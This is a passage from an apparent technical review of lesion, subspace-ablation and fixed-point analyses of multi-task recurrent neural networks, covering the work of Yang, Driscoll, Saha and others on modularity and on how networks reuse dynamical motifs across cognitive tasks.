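A fairer comparison would run the networks with noise, use the same number of trials as the recordings, and merge the conditions in the same way. If the networks trained without protection still had three peaks, noise and merging could not explain the single peak in monkeys. Researchers could also use the variance from shuffled trials as an estimate of $n$ and subtract it before computing FTV.

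Even a noise-free single peak would fit several explanations. Gated tanh networks that learned all their tasks together also typically had a single peak, even without protected weights. The recording site matters too, because the activity of a neuron that helps to choose an eye movement will vary about equally in both contexts, giving it an FTV near zero. The reference network has similar units in the group shared by both context-dependent tasks. A recording that mainly sampled such neurons would show a single peak even if another part of the brain contained separate groups for motion and colour.

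## Lesion experiments on clusters and subspaces

Recordings from monkeys show which neurons' activity varies with the stimulus in each task, but not whether the animal needs those neurons to perform it. In a trained network, a researcher can test whether a group of units is needed by silencing it and measuring the network's performance on every task again.

### What a lesion adds to activity

A unit may follow the stimulus closely, have high task variance and belong to a cluster, but silencing it has almost no effect if all its outgoing weights are close to zero. The reference network may well contain such units, since Yang's group trained it without a penalty on activity.

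*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examines another kind of recurrent network, trained on a task that depends on timing. Some of its 50 hidden units oscillated, and others became active one after another, like the "time cells" of animal brains. The network stayed accurate after the researchers removed about 20 units, starting with the fastest oscillators. When they removed units one at a time, the two largest drops in accuracy came from removing units outside the time-cell sequence. But all the drops were small, so their ranking is weak evidence about which units matter.

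Lesions can also miss units that matter. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough to perform the task, silencing one has no effect on performance, although silencing both would ruin it. This is a reason to silence whole clusters.

Suppose a lesion lowers accuracy on task A from 95 to 60 per cent and leaves task B at 95. The silenced units may serve task A specifically, or task A may be more fragile, so that any damage would impair it first. A second lesion that impairs B and spares A rules out the fragility explanation, because A cannot be both more and less fragile than B. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation and have long used it to argue that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain.

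Work on artificial networks has weakened that argument. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut (1995) trained to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so the network made better use of its recurrent connections when processing them. Damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the feedforward connections mainly impaired abstract words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so it had no separate module for either.

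Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are only the tails of a bell curve. If random lesions lower accuracy on two tasks by 30 points on average, and each drop varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the drops has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among 100 lesions, we would expect one to hurt task A about 35 points more than task B, and another to do the reverse. A researcher who reported only those two would seem to have found two modules.

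The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case should be judged alongside other evidence. For a trained network, that evidence includes the weights, the activity before the lesion and the effect of random lesions.

### Silencing each cluster

Yang's group silenced the clusters of the reference network one at a time and measured the change in performance on all twenty tasks. Their figure shows 12 clusters, which gives 240 comparisons. Driscoll and colleagues summarise the result as showing that silencing a cluster impaired the tasks that share a particular computation and left the others unaffected. Yang's group had identified the clusters from activity alone, before any lesion, so they could not have chosen them for having extreme lesion effects.

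However, the way the researchers chose the units guaranteed that the lesions would spare some tasks. Silencing a unit that is already silent throughout a task cannot affect that task. The impairments are more informative, because a unit whose activity varies strongly during a task might still be unnecessary for it.

A unit can be active during a task without varying with the stimulus. Unit R in the earlier example had an activity of 5 throughout the Go task, so its task variance was zero, but silencing it would still impair Go if other units depended on that constant input. If the network can still perform a task after losing a cluster that had no variance in that task, it evidently did not need such a constant input from the cluster.

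### The context-dependent decision circuit

The most convincing lesion experiments concern two tasks, Ctx DM 1 (judge by the first modality) and Ctx DM 2 (judge by the second). Yang and colleagues silenced three groups of units, which they had selected by fractional task variance (FTV). Group 1 varies mainly in Ctx DM 1, group 2 mainly in Ctx DM 2, and group 12 ("one-two") about equally in both.

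| Group silenced | Ctx DM 1 | Ctx DM 2 | DM 1, DM 2 and MultSen DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails | Intact | Intact |
| 2 | Intact | Fails | Intact |
| 12 | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |

The circuit described earlier explains the double dissociation between groups 1 and 2. In each context, the rule input silences the group that would pass on the irrelevant modality, and group 12 receives the remaining evidence. To examine the connections between groups, the researchers compared only units whose preferred input directions were within 30 degrees of each other, because averaging over all pairs would have mixed in connections between units that prefer different directions.

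DM 1 also depends on the first modality but survives the loss of group 1, probably because group 12 receives tuned input directly from both modalities. In DM 1 the second modality contains no stimulus, so this direct route carries only relevant evidence. In Ctx DM 1 the route carries evidence from both modalities, and without group 1 the relevant evidence loses its advantage over the irrelevant evidence.

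The exact score after a lesion of group 1 can help test this account. A network that weighs both modalities equally is right on about 75 per cent of Ctx DM 1 trials, so a score near that level would suggest that the direct route had taken over. A network that judges only by the second modality is right on about half, so a score near 50 per cent would suggest that group 2, no longer inhibited by group 1, was driving the decision.

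The lesion identifies group 12 as the one that every decision depends on. The output weights alone do not, because all three groups project to the output units. However, losing any large group that feeds the output might harm many tasks, and lesioning random groups of the same size would show how much damage to expect from size alone. This comparison matters less for groups 1 and 2, because each lesion impaired a different task and the connections predict which one.

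### Six lesions in a network with fifteen tasks

Driscoll's group repeated the experiment with clusters based on separate task periods. They set the output of every unit in a cluster to zero for the whole trial and scored the network on all fifteen tasks. Their six examples come from one softplus network with 128 units.

| Clusters silenced | Computation they serve | Example of a task that needs it | Example of a task that does not |
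|---|---|---|---|
| c | Delayed response | Responding from memory towards the stimulus | Tasks without a delayed response |
| f | Stimulus processing in Anti tasks | Responding from memory away from the stimulus | Responding from memory towards it |
| g | First modality | Comparing two successive stimuli in modality 1 | The same comparison in modality 2 |
| k | Second modality | Comparing two successive stimuli in modality 2 | The same comparison in modality 1 |
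| t and u | Memory for a category | Matching two stimuli by category | Comparing successive stimuli in modality 1 |
| a and b | Memory for an exact direction | Comparing successive stimuli in modality 1 | Matching two stimuli by category |

The lesions of g and k form a double dissociation between the modalities, and the last two rows form another between the two kinds of memory. The lesion of f is a single dissociation because it impairs Anti tasks and spares their counterparts, but none of the other examples does the reverse. Responding away from a stimulus could therefore simply be more fragile.

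In both tasks that require responding from memory, lesioning cluster c barely changed activity while the stimulus was on but disrupted the response. An analysis of whole trials could not have located the damage this precisely. Driscoll's group traced such lesion effects to changes in the network's fixed points, which the next section describes.

Two of the six lesions combine neighbouring clusters, t with u and a with b, because the cut through the tree is arbitrary. Driscoll's group count this as a limitation in linking clusters to computations. The researcher's choice of which clusters to merge could also affect how modular the network appears, for example if silencing t alone had a weak effect and silencing t and u together had a strong one.

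Lesioning every cluster and every larger branch of the tree would avoid the need to choose a cut. A tree with 26 clusters at its tips has 24 larger branches below the root, so this would take 50 lesions. Scoring fifteen tasks after each lesion takes 750 measurements, which is easy in a network of this size. The results would show at which level of the tree a deficit becomes specific, and would include the 18 clusters that do not appear in the six examples.

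Driscoll's group trained networks with non-negative activity and a penalty on activity, a combination that favours giving separate computations to separate units. This makes it less surprising that lesions had such specific effects. The group did find this surprising, because every unit can connect to every other and they had not added any constraint meant to produce modules. The result need not hold for networks with other activation functions.

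### Ablating directions instead of units

In tanh networks, tasks may occupy separate subspaces that do not line up with units, so silencing units is the wrong test. Saha and colleagues developed a test for subspaces. They multiply the population state $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Q\mathbf{h} = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{res}\,]$$

The first block should contain the directions the network needs for task A, and the second those it needs for task B. The residual block holds the remaining directions. Without it, the method would have to assign every direction to task A or task B, even though the network also performs other tasks and A and B may share some processing.

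The researchers compare three kinds of matrix, from the most restricted to the least:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- A rotation (or, more generally, an orthogonal matrix) can use any directions, as long as the blocks are perpendicular.
- A general invertible matrix also allows blocks that are not perpendicular.

A small example shows why the third kind can help. Suppose task A moves the state of two units along $(1, 0)$ and task B moves it along $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we remove the direction $(1, 0)$ at right angles, task B's movement shrinks to $(0, 0.8)$ and loses 36 per cent of its variance. The matrix

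$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the two directions into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero and applying $Q^{-1}$ then removes task A's movement and leaves all of task B's. As with dPCA, reading out a signal and removing it without harming another can require different axes.

Saha's group limit the condition number of $Q$, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any vector, because a sufficiently extreme matrix could separate two directions that are almost the same. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the matrix above has one of 2. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.99 instead of 0.6, separating them would take a condition number of about 14.

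To find $Q$, the researchers train it together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$:

$$L = L_{task}\big(f_A(\mathbf{z}_A), y^A\big) + L_{task}\big(f_B(\mathbf{z}_B), y^B\big) + \lambda L_{reg}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and $L_{reg}$ keeps $Q$ within the chosen family. The loss requires each block to be sufficient for its own task, but it doesn't require the other blocks to lack that information, so the ablation tests whether the block is also necessary. If the residual contained a usable copy of task A's information, the network might still perform task A without $\mathbf{z}_A$.

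For the ablation, the researchers run the full network on new trials. At every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, apply $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue from the altered state. They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

$$DDI = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\ 0\Big)$$

The selective drop $\Delta_i^{sel}$ is the loss of accuracy on task $i$ when its own subspace is removed, and the collateral drop $\Delta_i^{col}$ is the loss when the other task's subspace is removed. The index is positive only if the smaller selective drop exceeds the larger collateral drop.

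In their eleven-task networks, the researchers compared Anti with DM 1, the pair that Yang's group had called disjoint.

| Decomposition | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, silencing units is nearly as selective as silencing directions. In the tanh network, silencing the units with the most extreme FTVs impairs other tasks so much that the index is zero, and even a learned choice of units barely helps, but a rotation or a general linear map does separate the tasks. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that tanh networks have functional structure that is not aligned with individual units.

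Part of the increase from one level to the next comes from the procedure. Training for the rotation starts from the FTV ranking, and training for the general map starts from the learned rotation. The researchers keep whichever version scores best during training on a proxy for the index, so a more flexible map cannot score worse on that proxy than its starting point. The proxy adds up the selective drops and ignores collateral damage, so the final index can still fall slightly, as it does from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network. The direction of the change is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the jump from 0.08 to 0.37 is more informative.

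The softplus network's index of 0.73 means that each task lost at least 73 percentage points of accuracy, so the network was correct on at most 27 per cent of DM 1 trials. If it had lost only its ability to compare the two stimuli and still responded towards one of them, it would have been correct about half the time. The ablation must therefore have disrupted more than the comparison, perhaps the route from the stimuli to the response. The tanh network's index of 0.47 allows accuracy of up to 53 per cent on DM 1, so losing the comparison alone could explain its result.

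### The motion and colour task

In an appendix, Saha's group applied the method to a task that resembles the two Ctx DM tasks. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a context signal that indicates which of the two to judge. The group trained ten tanh networks with 256 units each, then looked for one subspace for motion decisions and another of equal dimension for colour decisions.

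Neither units nor rotations separated the two at any of the six dimensionalities tested, from 2 to 50. General linear maps did separate them, and the index averaged 0.277 with 15 dimensions per subspace. Using more than about 15 to 20 dimensions helped little. The accuracies below are averaged over the ten networks and also include an ablation of the residual.

| Ablated subspace | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
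|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give selective drops of 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and collateral drops of 0.026 for motion and 0.036 for colour. The index is therefore $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$.

The index can in principle approach 1, but guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy here, so an ablation that reduces the network to guessing lowers accuracy by only 37 points. The observed index of 0.28 is about three quarters of that maximum. In the eleven-task network, accuracy can fall much further because a wrong response can point almost anywhere on the circle. The difference between 0.28 and 0.47 therefore does not show that motion and colour are less separate than Anti and DM 1.

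Ablating the residual lowers performance on both decisions by about 15 points. The residual evidently contains something that both decisions depend on, or supports both indirectly, much as group 12 serves both contexts in the reference network. The motion and colour subspaces resemble groups 1 and 2, except that they are not aligned with individual units or perpendicular to each other.

In the same networks, Saha's group found signals that could be decoded but were not needed for accurate performance. They used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. The predictions reached $R^2$ values of 0.77 and 0.76, and the directions were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either direction at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

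Removing the context direction had just as little effect, although activity along it predicted the context almost perfectly and the network cannot do the task without context information. One likely reason is that the context signal stays on throughout the trial, so the input supplies the information again at every step. Ablating a direction only tests whether the network needs the activity along that direction, since the same information may be available in other directions or in the current input.

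### How far the controls go

The main objection to these subspaces is that the researchers fitted them to the same tasks they then separated. With 256 dimensions available, a flexible map might find a split that looks modular in any network. Saha's group ran several controls for this, but used the most direct ones only on the motion and colour networks.

| Control | Eleven-task networks | Motion and colour networks |
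|---|---|---|
| New trials for the ablation | 500 per task | 500 per task |
| Different subspace dimensions | Several | Six, from 2 to 50 |
| Random maps with the same amount of stretching | None | 100 for each learned map |
| Maps trained on shuffled targets | None | Five per network |

In the control experiment, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled targets. No control map reached the index of the learned map for its network. These results rule out the simplest version of the objection, that flexibility alone produces a dissociation.

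But the random maps may be too weak a comparison. With a random rotation, a 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space contains about 6 per cent of the variance on average, and the learned subspaces probably contain more. Removing a random subspace may therefore leave both tasks largely intact, which also gives an index near zero. A stricter comparison would randomly divide the 30 combined dimensions of the motion and colour subspaces into two new sets of 15. If the learned division still had a much higher index, the difference could not come merely from removing more activity.

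Testing on new trials guards against a map that fits the noise or the particular trials used in training. But the new trials come from the same tasks with the same kinds of stimuli, so they do not test whether, for instance, the DM 1 subspace would also support a decision task left out of the fit.

For the eleven-task networks, the main evidence against an artefact is that the same flexible maps do not produce a dissociation for every pair of tasks. The main text covers only Anti and DM 1, but the appendix includes two further pairs that the method fails to separate. For DM 1 and Dly DM 1, the highest index over all linear settings was 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network. For DM 1 and Ctx DM 1, it was 0.05 and 0.002.

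These low values are hard to interpret further because the index is zero both when there is no dissociation and when the dissociation is one-sided. Suppose one subspace serves only Dly DM 1 and another serves both tasks. Ablating the first lowers Dly DM 1 by 70 points and spares DM 1, while ablating the second lowers both by 70. The smaller selective drop and the larger collateral drop are then both 70 points, so the index is zero. We would expect this pattern if Dly DM 1 used everything in DM 1 and added a memory, the relation that Yang's group called inclusive. One has to look at the four drops separately to distinguish this relation from complete overlap.

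These experiments cover three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. The only pair with a clear dissociation was chosen because its tasks have little in common, so it cannot show how often tanh networks separate tasks.

### Zero as a replacement value

All these experiments set activity to zero, a value that may never occur in the network's normal operation. Suppose two softplus units have activities of 5 and 3. Setting the state to zero along the direction $(1, 1)$ leaves activities of 1 and −1, but a softplus unit cannot have a negative activity. The rest of the network then receives a pattern that never occurred in training, and its errors may result from that abnormal input rather than from the loss of particular information.

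Silencing whole units avoids negative values, but it can still remove a constant input that other units depend on. For example, a unit with a steady activity of 5 adds 2 to the input of a unit it connects to with weight 0.4. Silencing the first unit removes that input, even though its steady activity carried no information about the stimulus.

A gentler intervention than setting units to zero is to replace each unit's activity with its average over stimulus conditions, computed separately for each task and time step. A unit with steady activity would be unaffected, while a unit that varies with the stimulus would lose only that variation. If the network could still perform a task after this replacement but failed when the same units were set to zero, the task would depend on the units' baseline but not on the stimulus information they carry. This distinction is especially important for clusters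 based on task variance, which excludes the baseline.

The problem is probably smaller in tanh networks, where zero lies in the middle of each unit's range. But average activity in a task can still be far from zero, and the ablation acts at every time step, so small disturbances can build up over a trial. A general disturbance alone is unlikely to explain why removing one subspace impaired motion decisions and removing the other impaired colour decisions, with the other decision almost spared each time. Anti and DM 1 place different demands on the network, so one task might simply be less affected by a particular disturbance than the other. Repeating the ablation with task averages instead of zero would therefore be more informative for those two tasks.

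## How components are reused across tasks

Lesions and ablations can show which parts of a network a task depends on, but not whether a part does the same job in every task that uses it. Researchers have made three claims about how tasks share components. The weakest is that related tasks produce similar vectors of activity. A stronger claim is that networks reuse dynamics, so that the same fixed points hold a memory or drive a decision in several tasks. The strongest is free recombination, in which a network performs an unfamiliar task by combining parts of familiar ones. Each claim needs its own test because evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

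### Task vectors

Yang's group represented each task by a single vector. They averaged the population state over all of a task's stimulus conditions, near the end of the stimulus period, when activity had settled:

$$\mathbf{v}_A = \langle \mathbf{r}(j, t_{end}) \rangle_j$$

If "add a delay" is a separate part of a task, adding it to Go and adding it to Anti should shift the task vector in the same way:

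$$\mathbf{v}_{Dly\,Go} - \mathbf{v}_{Go} \approx \mathbf{v}_{Dly\,Anti} - \mathbf{v}_{Anti}$$

The two shifts were very similar when plotted on the top two principal components, and this result held across 20 networks. In 40 networks, the shift from Ctx DM 1 to Ctx DM 2 also resembled the shift from Ctx Dly DM 1 to Ctx Dly DM 2. These relations did not come from the inputs, because each task has its own rule channel.

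However, a two-dimensional plot can make shifts look more alike than they are. Suppose the four task vectors differ by an anti effect $\mathbf{a}$, a delay effect $\mathbf{b}$ and an interaction $\mathbf{c}$, which is the part of the delay's effect that reverses between Go and Anti. Let the three be perpendicular, with lengths 3, 2 and 1.9. The top two components of these four points are $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, so the plot leaves out $\mathbf{c}$ and shows a perfect rectangle. In the full space, the cosine of the angle between the two shifts is

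$$\frac{b^2 - c^2}{b^2 + c^2} = \frac{4 - 3.61}{4 + 3.61} = 0.05$$

and they are almost perpendicular.

Measuring the angles in the full space is safer. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) does this with the parallelism score, the average cosine between shifts in activity that represent the same change of rule in different contexts. The task combines one of four logical rules with one of four sensory and one of four motor rules, which gives 64 combinations. A change from one logical rule to another can occur with any of the 16 pairs of sensory and motor rules, and the score compares the 16 shifts. In brain scans of people doing the task, the score averaged 0.22 for logical rules, 0.15 for sensory rules and 0.29 for motor rules in the regions where it was significant. Noise lowers the cosines,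 so the underlying shifts may be more parallel than measured.

A task vector describes the state in which a network processes its stimuli, but not what the network does with them. Because task vectors are averaged over stimulus directions, even perfectly parallel ones would provide little information about how a network remembers. For example, if two units represent four directions as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), these average to zero, so the task vector doesn't show which direction the network remembers.

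### Adding and subtracting rule inputs

Yang's group next tested whether the same arithmetic works for performance. They left the Dly Anti channel of the rule input off, set the Anti and Dly Go channels to 1, and set the Go channel to −1. The recurrent units then receive

$$\mathbf{w}_{Anti} + (\mathbf{w}_{Dly\,Go} - \mathbf{w}_{Go})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_A$ lists the weights from task A's rule channel to the units. Across 40 networks, this combination produced good performance on Dly Anti, while Anti alone and Anti + Dly Go did not. Part of the reason may be that the coefficients of the successful sum add up to 1, as they always did in training, whereas those of Anti + Dly Go add up to 2.

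The arithmetic also worked for a context-dependent task. Among the combinations tried, the networks performed Ctx Dly DM 1 best with Ctx Dly DM 2 + (Ctx DM 1 − Ctx DM 2).

Adding and subtracting task inputs failed for the matching tasks. The input DMC + (DNMS − DNMC) should turn matching by category into matching by direction, but the networks could not perform DMS with it. They apparently had no operation for switching from categories to directions that worked for both matches and non-matches.

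The networks had already learned Dly Anti through its own rule channel, which limits what the successes show. The group found that the rule weights follow roughly the same arithmetic, so the sum may work simply because it is close to the weights for Dly Anti. This is good evidence that training captured the relation between the four tasks, but it does not show that the networks could have performed Dly Anti without practising it. A stricter test would leave Dly Anti out of training and then apply the sum.

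### Learning through the rule input alone

If a network already has every component a new task needs, it should learn the task without changing its recurrent weights. Yang's group tested this by training networks on a few tasks, freezing all their weights, and then training only the weights from a new rule channel. In a network of 256 units, only 256 weights can change.

These few weights can do a lot. The rule input adds a constant to each unit's drive, which moves the unit to a different point on the softplus curve. The slope of the curve at that point determines how strongly the unit responds to small changes in its other inputs:

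$$f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The slope of a unit's response is about 0.05 at a drive of −3 and 0.95 at a drive of 3. A rule input that raises the drive from −3 to 3 therefore makes the unit about 20 times as responsive without changing any of its connections.

Networks that had learned Go, Dly Go and Anti learned Dly Anti much faster than networks that had learned three context-dependent decision tasks. The networks trained on the decision tasks learned Ctx Dly DM 1 faster. Both differences appeared whether training changed all the weights or only the new rule weights.

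The networks with unrelated pre-training did learn Dly Anti through the rule input, but slowly. A preliminary analysis suggested that they used units whose preferred direction differs between the stimulus and the response. Such units can presumably turn a stimulus into an opposite response without a dedicated anti computation. Success after rule-only training is therefore weak evidence that a network already had the right components. Fast learning is better evidence, but determining whether the network uses the same mechanism as before requires examining its dynamics.

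### Fixed points and interpolation between inputs

Driscoll and colleagues analysed these dynamics using fixed points. In their paper, Go is called DelayPro, Dly Go is MemoryPro, Anti is DelayAnti, Dly Anti is MemoryAnti, and RT Go is ReactPro.

Within a task period the inputs $\mathbf{u}$ are constant, so the same function $F$ takes the population state from each step to the next. A fixed point is a state $\mathbf{h}^*$ with $F(\mathbf{h}^*, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{h}^*$. To find such states, a program searches for values of $\mathbf{h}$ that make

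$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Driscoll's group accepted values of $q$ from $10^{-15}$ up to $10^{-3}$. At the upper end, the state still moves by about 0.045 per time step, so some of their "fixed points" are really places where activity changes slowly.

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement $\delta\mathbf{h}$ changes approximately linearly, $\delta\mathbf{h}_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta\mathbf{h}_t$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. The eigenvalues of $J$ determine how much the displacement grows or shrinks in different directions. After 20 steps, a displacement in a direction with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks to 12 per cent of its original size, one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows almost sevenfold, and one with eigenvalue 0.999 hardly changes. Different combinations of eigenvalues are useful for different computations.

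| Structure | Eigenvalues at its fixed points | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Stable point | All below 1 | Preparing for a stimulus, or storing a category |
| Saddle point | Some above 1, the rest below | Pushing the state to one side of a decision boundary |
| Ring attractor | One near 1, the rest below | Remembering a direction |
| Plane attractor | Two near 1, the rest below | Remembering a direction and a strength |

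To compare two tasks or task periods, Driscoll's group interpolated between their inputs:

$$\mathbf{u}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_2$$

They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. A network can have hundreds of fixed points, so they usually followed the one closest to the population state at the end of the task period. If its position and local dynamics stayed roughly the same, they concluded that the two conditions share a dynamical motif. If the fixed-point structure changed abruptly (a bifurcation), they classed the motifs as distinct.

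### One ring for several memory tasks

The simplest example is a network trained only on Dly Go. Before the stimulus, the network's state settles at a stable fixed point surrounded by a ring of other fixed points. The stimulus then drives the state outwards, to a place that depends on the stimulus direction. This movement is perpendicular to the output weights, so the network does not respond yet.

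When the stimulus disappears, the inputs and the fixed points return to exactly what they were before it. But the state now starts far from the centre, so it settles on the ring instead, where its position stores the direction. The same inputs can therefore either keep the network in its pre-stimulus state or maintain a memory of the direction, depending on where the state was when they began.

At the go signal, the fixation input drops to zero and the ring rotates towards the directions that the outputs read. For example, if a ring of radius 2 tilts by 30 degrees, its projection onto those directions grows from 0 to $2 \sin 30° = 1$. Driscoll's group found an approximate ring at every step as they interpolated between the memory and response inputs, so the network seems to use the same attractor for memory and response.

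A network trained on both Dly Go and Dly Anti also has only one ring for both. The tasks diverge while the stimulus is on. Each stimulus produces two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule shifts the unstable point, and the state moves towards one stable point in Dly Go and the other in Dly Anti. After that, position on the ring corresponds to the direction of the response. A stimulus at 90 degrees in Dly Go and one at 270 degrees in Dly Anti therefore end in the same kind of memory.

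The group trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise, and found that they still shared motifs. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the sharing, although it may still affect whether units form clusters.

In a network trained on 15 tasks, the group found a shared ring for remembering exact directions and two shared stable points for remembering which of two categories a stimulus belongs to. They demonstrated the ring by interpolating between the tasks Dly DM 1 and Dly DM 2. Other tasks also seem to use the ring, but the evidence for them is less direct and comes mainly from the variance matrix.

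### A continuous path and a break

Driscoll's group examined two pairs of tasks in detail while the stimulus was on. The category tasks, DMC and DNMC, both require the network to decide which side of a boundary the first stimulus is on. The network's state starts from nearby places in the two tasks and moves in similar directions. Interpolating between the rules produced a continuous path of fixed points, both stable and unstable. The unstable ones push the state away from the category boundary, and their largest eigenvalue stayed similar along the path.

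For this pair of tasks, the group followed the closest unstable fixed point because it seemed more relevant to the decision than the closest fixed point overall, which was stable. That choice required judgement, but it matters little here because the tasks shared both fixed points.

Anti and RT Go gave the opposite result. The two tasks use mostly separate subspaces, and their states started far apart. Partway through the interpolation, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different location, and its largest eigenvalue crossed 1. The method therefore does not find shared motifs everywhere. Because the tasks differ in both the direction and the timing of the response, this comparison can't identify which difference causes this jump.

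Across all pairs of tasks, the distances between starting states and the angles between movements varied continuously and did not form separate "shared" and "not shared" groups. The two pairs are best seen as examples from opposite ends of this range.

A break is also weaker evidence than a continuous path, because it may depend on how the researcher gets from one input to the other. Consider a single unit that excites itself with strength $g$ and settles where

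$$x = \tanh(gx + u)$$

With $g = 2$, the only fixed point is near −1 when the input $u$ is −1, and near 1 when $u$ is 1. If we raise $u$ from −1 in steps of 0.1, the fixed point near −1 moves gradually to −0.80 at $u = 0.5$. At $u = 0.6$ it disappears, leaving only one at 0.99. Suppose another input can weaken the self-excitation, for instance by silencing other units that contribute to it. We can then lower $g$ to 0.5, raise $u$ from −1 to 1, and restore $g$ to 2. The fixed point moves between the same end states without a jump.

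Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that interpolation can prove two motifs distinct, since nobody can check every path. Their rule for choosing the relevant fixed point can also cause a jump. For example, a unit that starts from $x = 0$ settles at the upper fixed point as soon as $u$ is positive, although the lower one exists until $u$ reaches about 0.53.

Continuity alone is also not enough to show that a motif is shared. On the smooth path, the unit's fixed point moves from near −1 to near 1, and these values could represent opposite decisions. It therefore matters that location and local dynamics also stay roughly the same.

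The analysis takes a lot of work for each pair of tasks, and newer methods are meant to make it easier. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) returned to the 15-task network and interpolated the fixation input between its memory and response values. At each step it measured how strongly the network's dynamics amplify the effects of weight changes, which does not require locating fixed points. The amplification peaked at different input values in different tasks. The paper confirmed the transition with fixed points only for Dly Go, and notes that amplification alone cannot establish reuse. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) makes a similarly cautious claim, that its analysis of how activity responds over time provides a useful map of task reuse. Such maps could help researchers choose which pairs of tasks to examine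 in detail.

### Fixed points after a lesion

Motifs also help explain why silencing a cluster of units impairs some tasks and not others. Driscoll and colleagues repeated the search for fixed points in lesioned networks. After they silenced the cluster that serves delayed responses, the fixed points for the stimulus period of Dly Go and Dly Anti barely moved. In the response period, however, the ring no longer rotated far enough towards the output directions, so the response failed.

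Silencing the cluster for anti stimuli changed the fixed points only slightly in Dly Go but markedly in Dly Anti. In both experiments, silencing a cluster disrupted the computation that its activity had suggested it performed. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy, which could have many causes, but the caveat about setting activity to zero also applies.

### Learning Dly Anti from its parts

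The most direct test of whether networks reuse dynamics controls which motifs a network has before it is trained on a new task. Driscoll's group chose Dly Anti as the new task because each of its periods resembles a period of some other task. They pre-trained networks in one of four ways, with five networks per condition, then froze all the existing weights and trained only the weights from the Dly Anti rule channel.

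| Pre-training | Relevant motifs available | Learning of Dly Anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti stimulus and memory | Fast |
| Anti and Dly Go | Anti stimulus and memory | About as fast and as good |
| Go and Dly Go | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Very poor |

The comparison between the middle two rows is the strongest part of the experiment. Both groups had learned two tasks, one of which was Dly Go, so the amount of prior training is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference depended on whether the other task required a response away from the stimulus.

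The group then checked whether the fast learners used the old motifs. In networks pre-trained on Anti and Dly Go, activity in the new task overlapped strongly with activity in Anti while the stimulus was on and with activity in Dly Go during the memory period. Interpolation gave continuous paths connecting the new task's fixed points to those of Anti in the stimulus period and to those of Dly Go in the response period. The new task therefore combined dynamics from two tasks within a single trial.

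Networks pre-trained on Go and Dly Go also reused the memory ring, but their anti computation was new. Their activity during the stimulus overlapped little with activity in Go, and the interpolation broke down. Because the recurrent weights were frozen, the new rule input must have produced this computation through existing connections. A network's motifs therefore depend on its inputs as well as its weights, and training the inputs can create new motifs.

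The group repeated the experiment with each of the 15 tasks held out in turn. Pre-training helped early on with nearly all of them. The group expected it to help least with DMS, DNMS and RT Anti, the three tasks with a period that stood alone in the variance matrix. Networks that could adjust only their rule weights learned DMS and DNMS less well than networks that could change all their weights. Both kinds of network learned RT Anti easily.

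DMS is also the task on which summing the rule inputs failed in the earlier study. The two groups used somewhat different versions of the task, but both results suggest that exact matching relies on dynamics that few other tasks provide.

### When networks share attractors by default

Driscoll and colleagues attribute shared motifs mainly to the tasks' common subtasks. But networks may also reuse attractors when tasks have little in common. Turner and Barak (2023) studied this in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* by training tanh networks on pairs of simple tasks, such as holding one of two values or producing an oscillation. Each task had its own input and output channels, and all tasks had the same input and output statistics.

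The overlap between the two tasks depended on how training treated the inactive task's output. When only the active task's output counted, the two tasks used the same region of the space of population states, and in nearly all of the 30 networks a linear classifier could not separate their activity. Networks trained to keep the inactive output at zero developed separate attractors for the two tasks.

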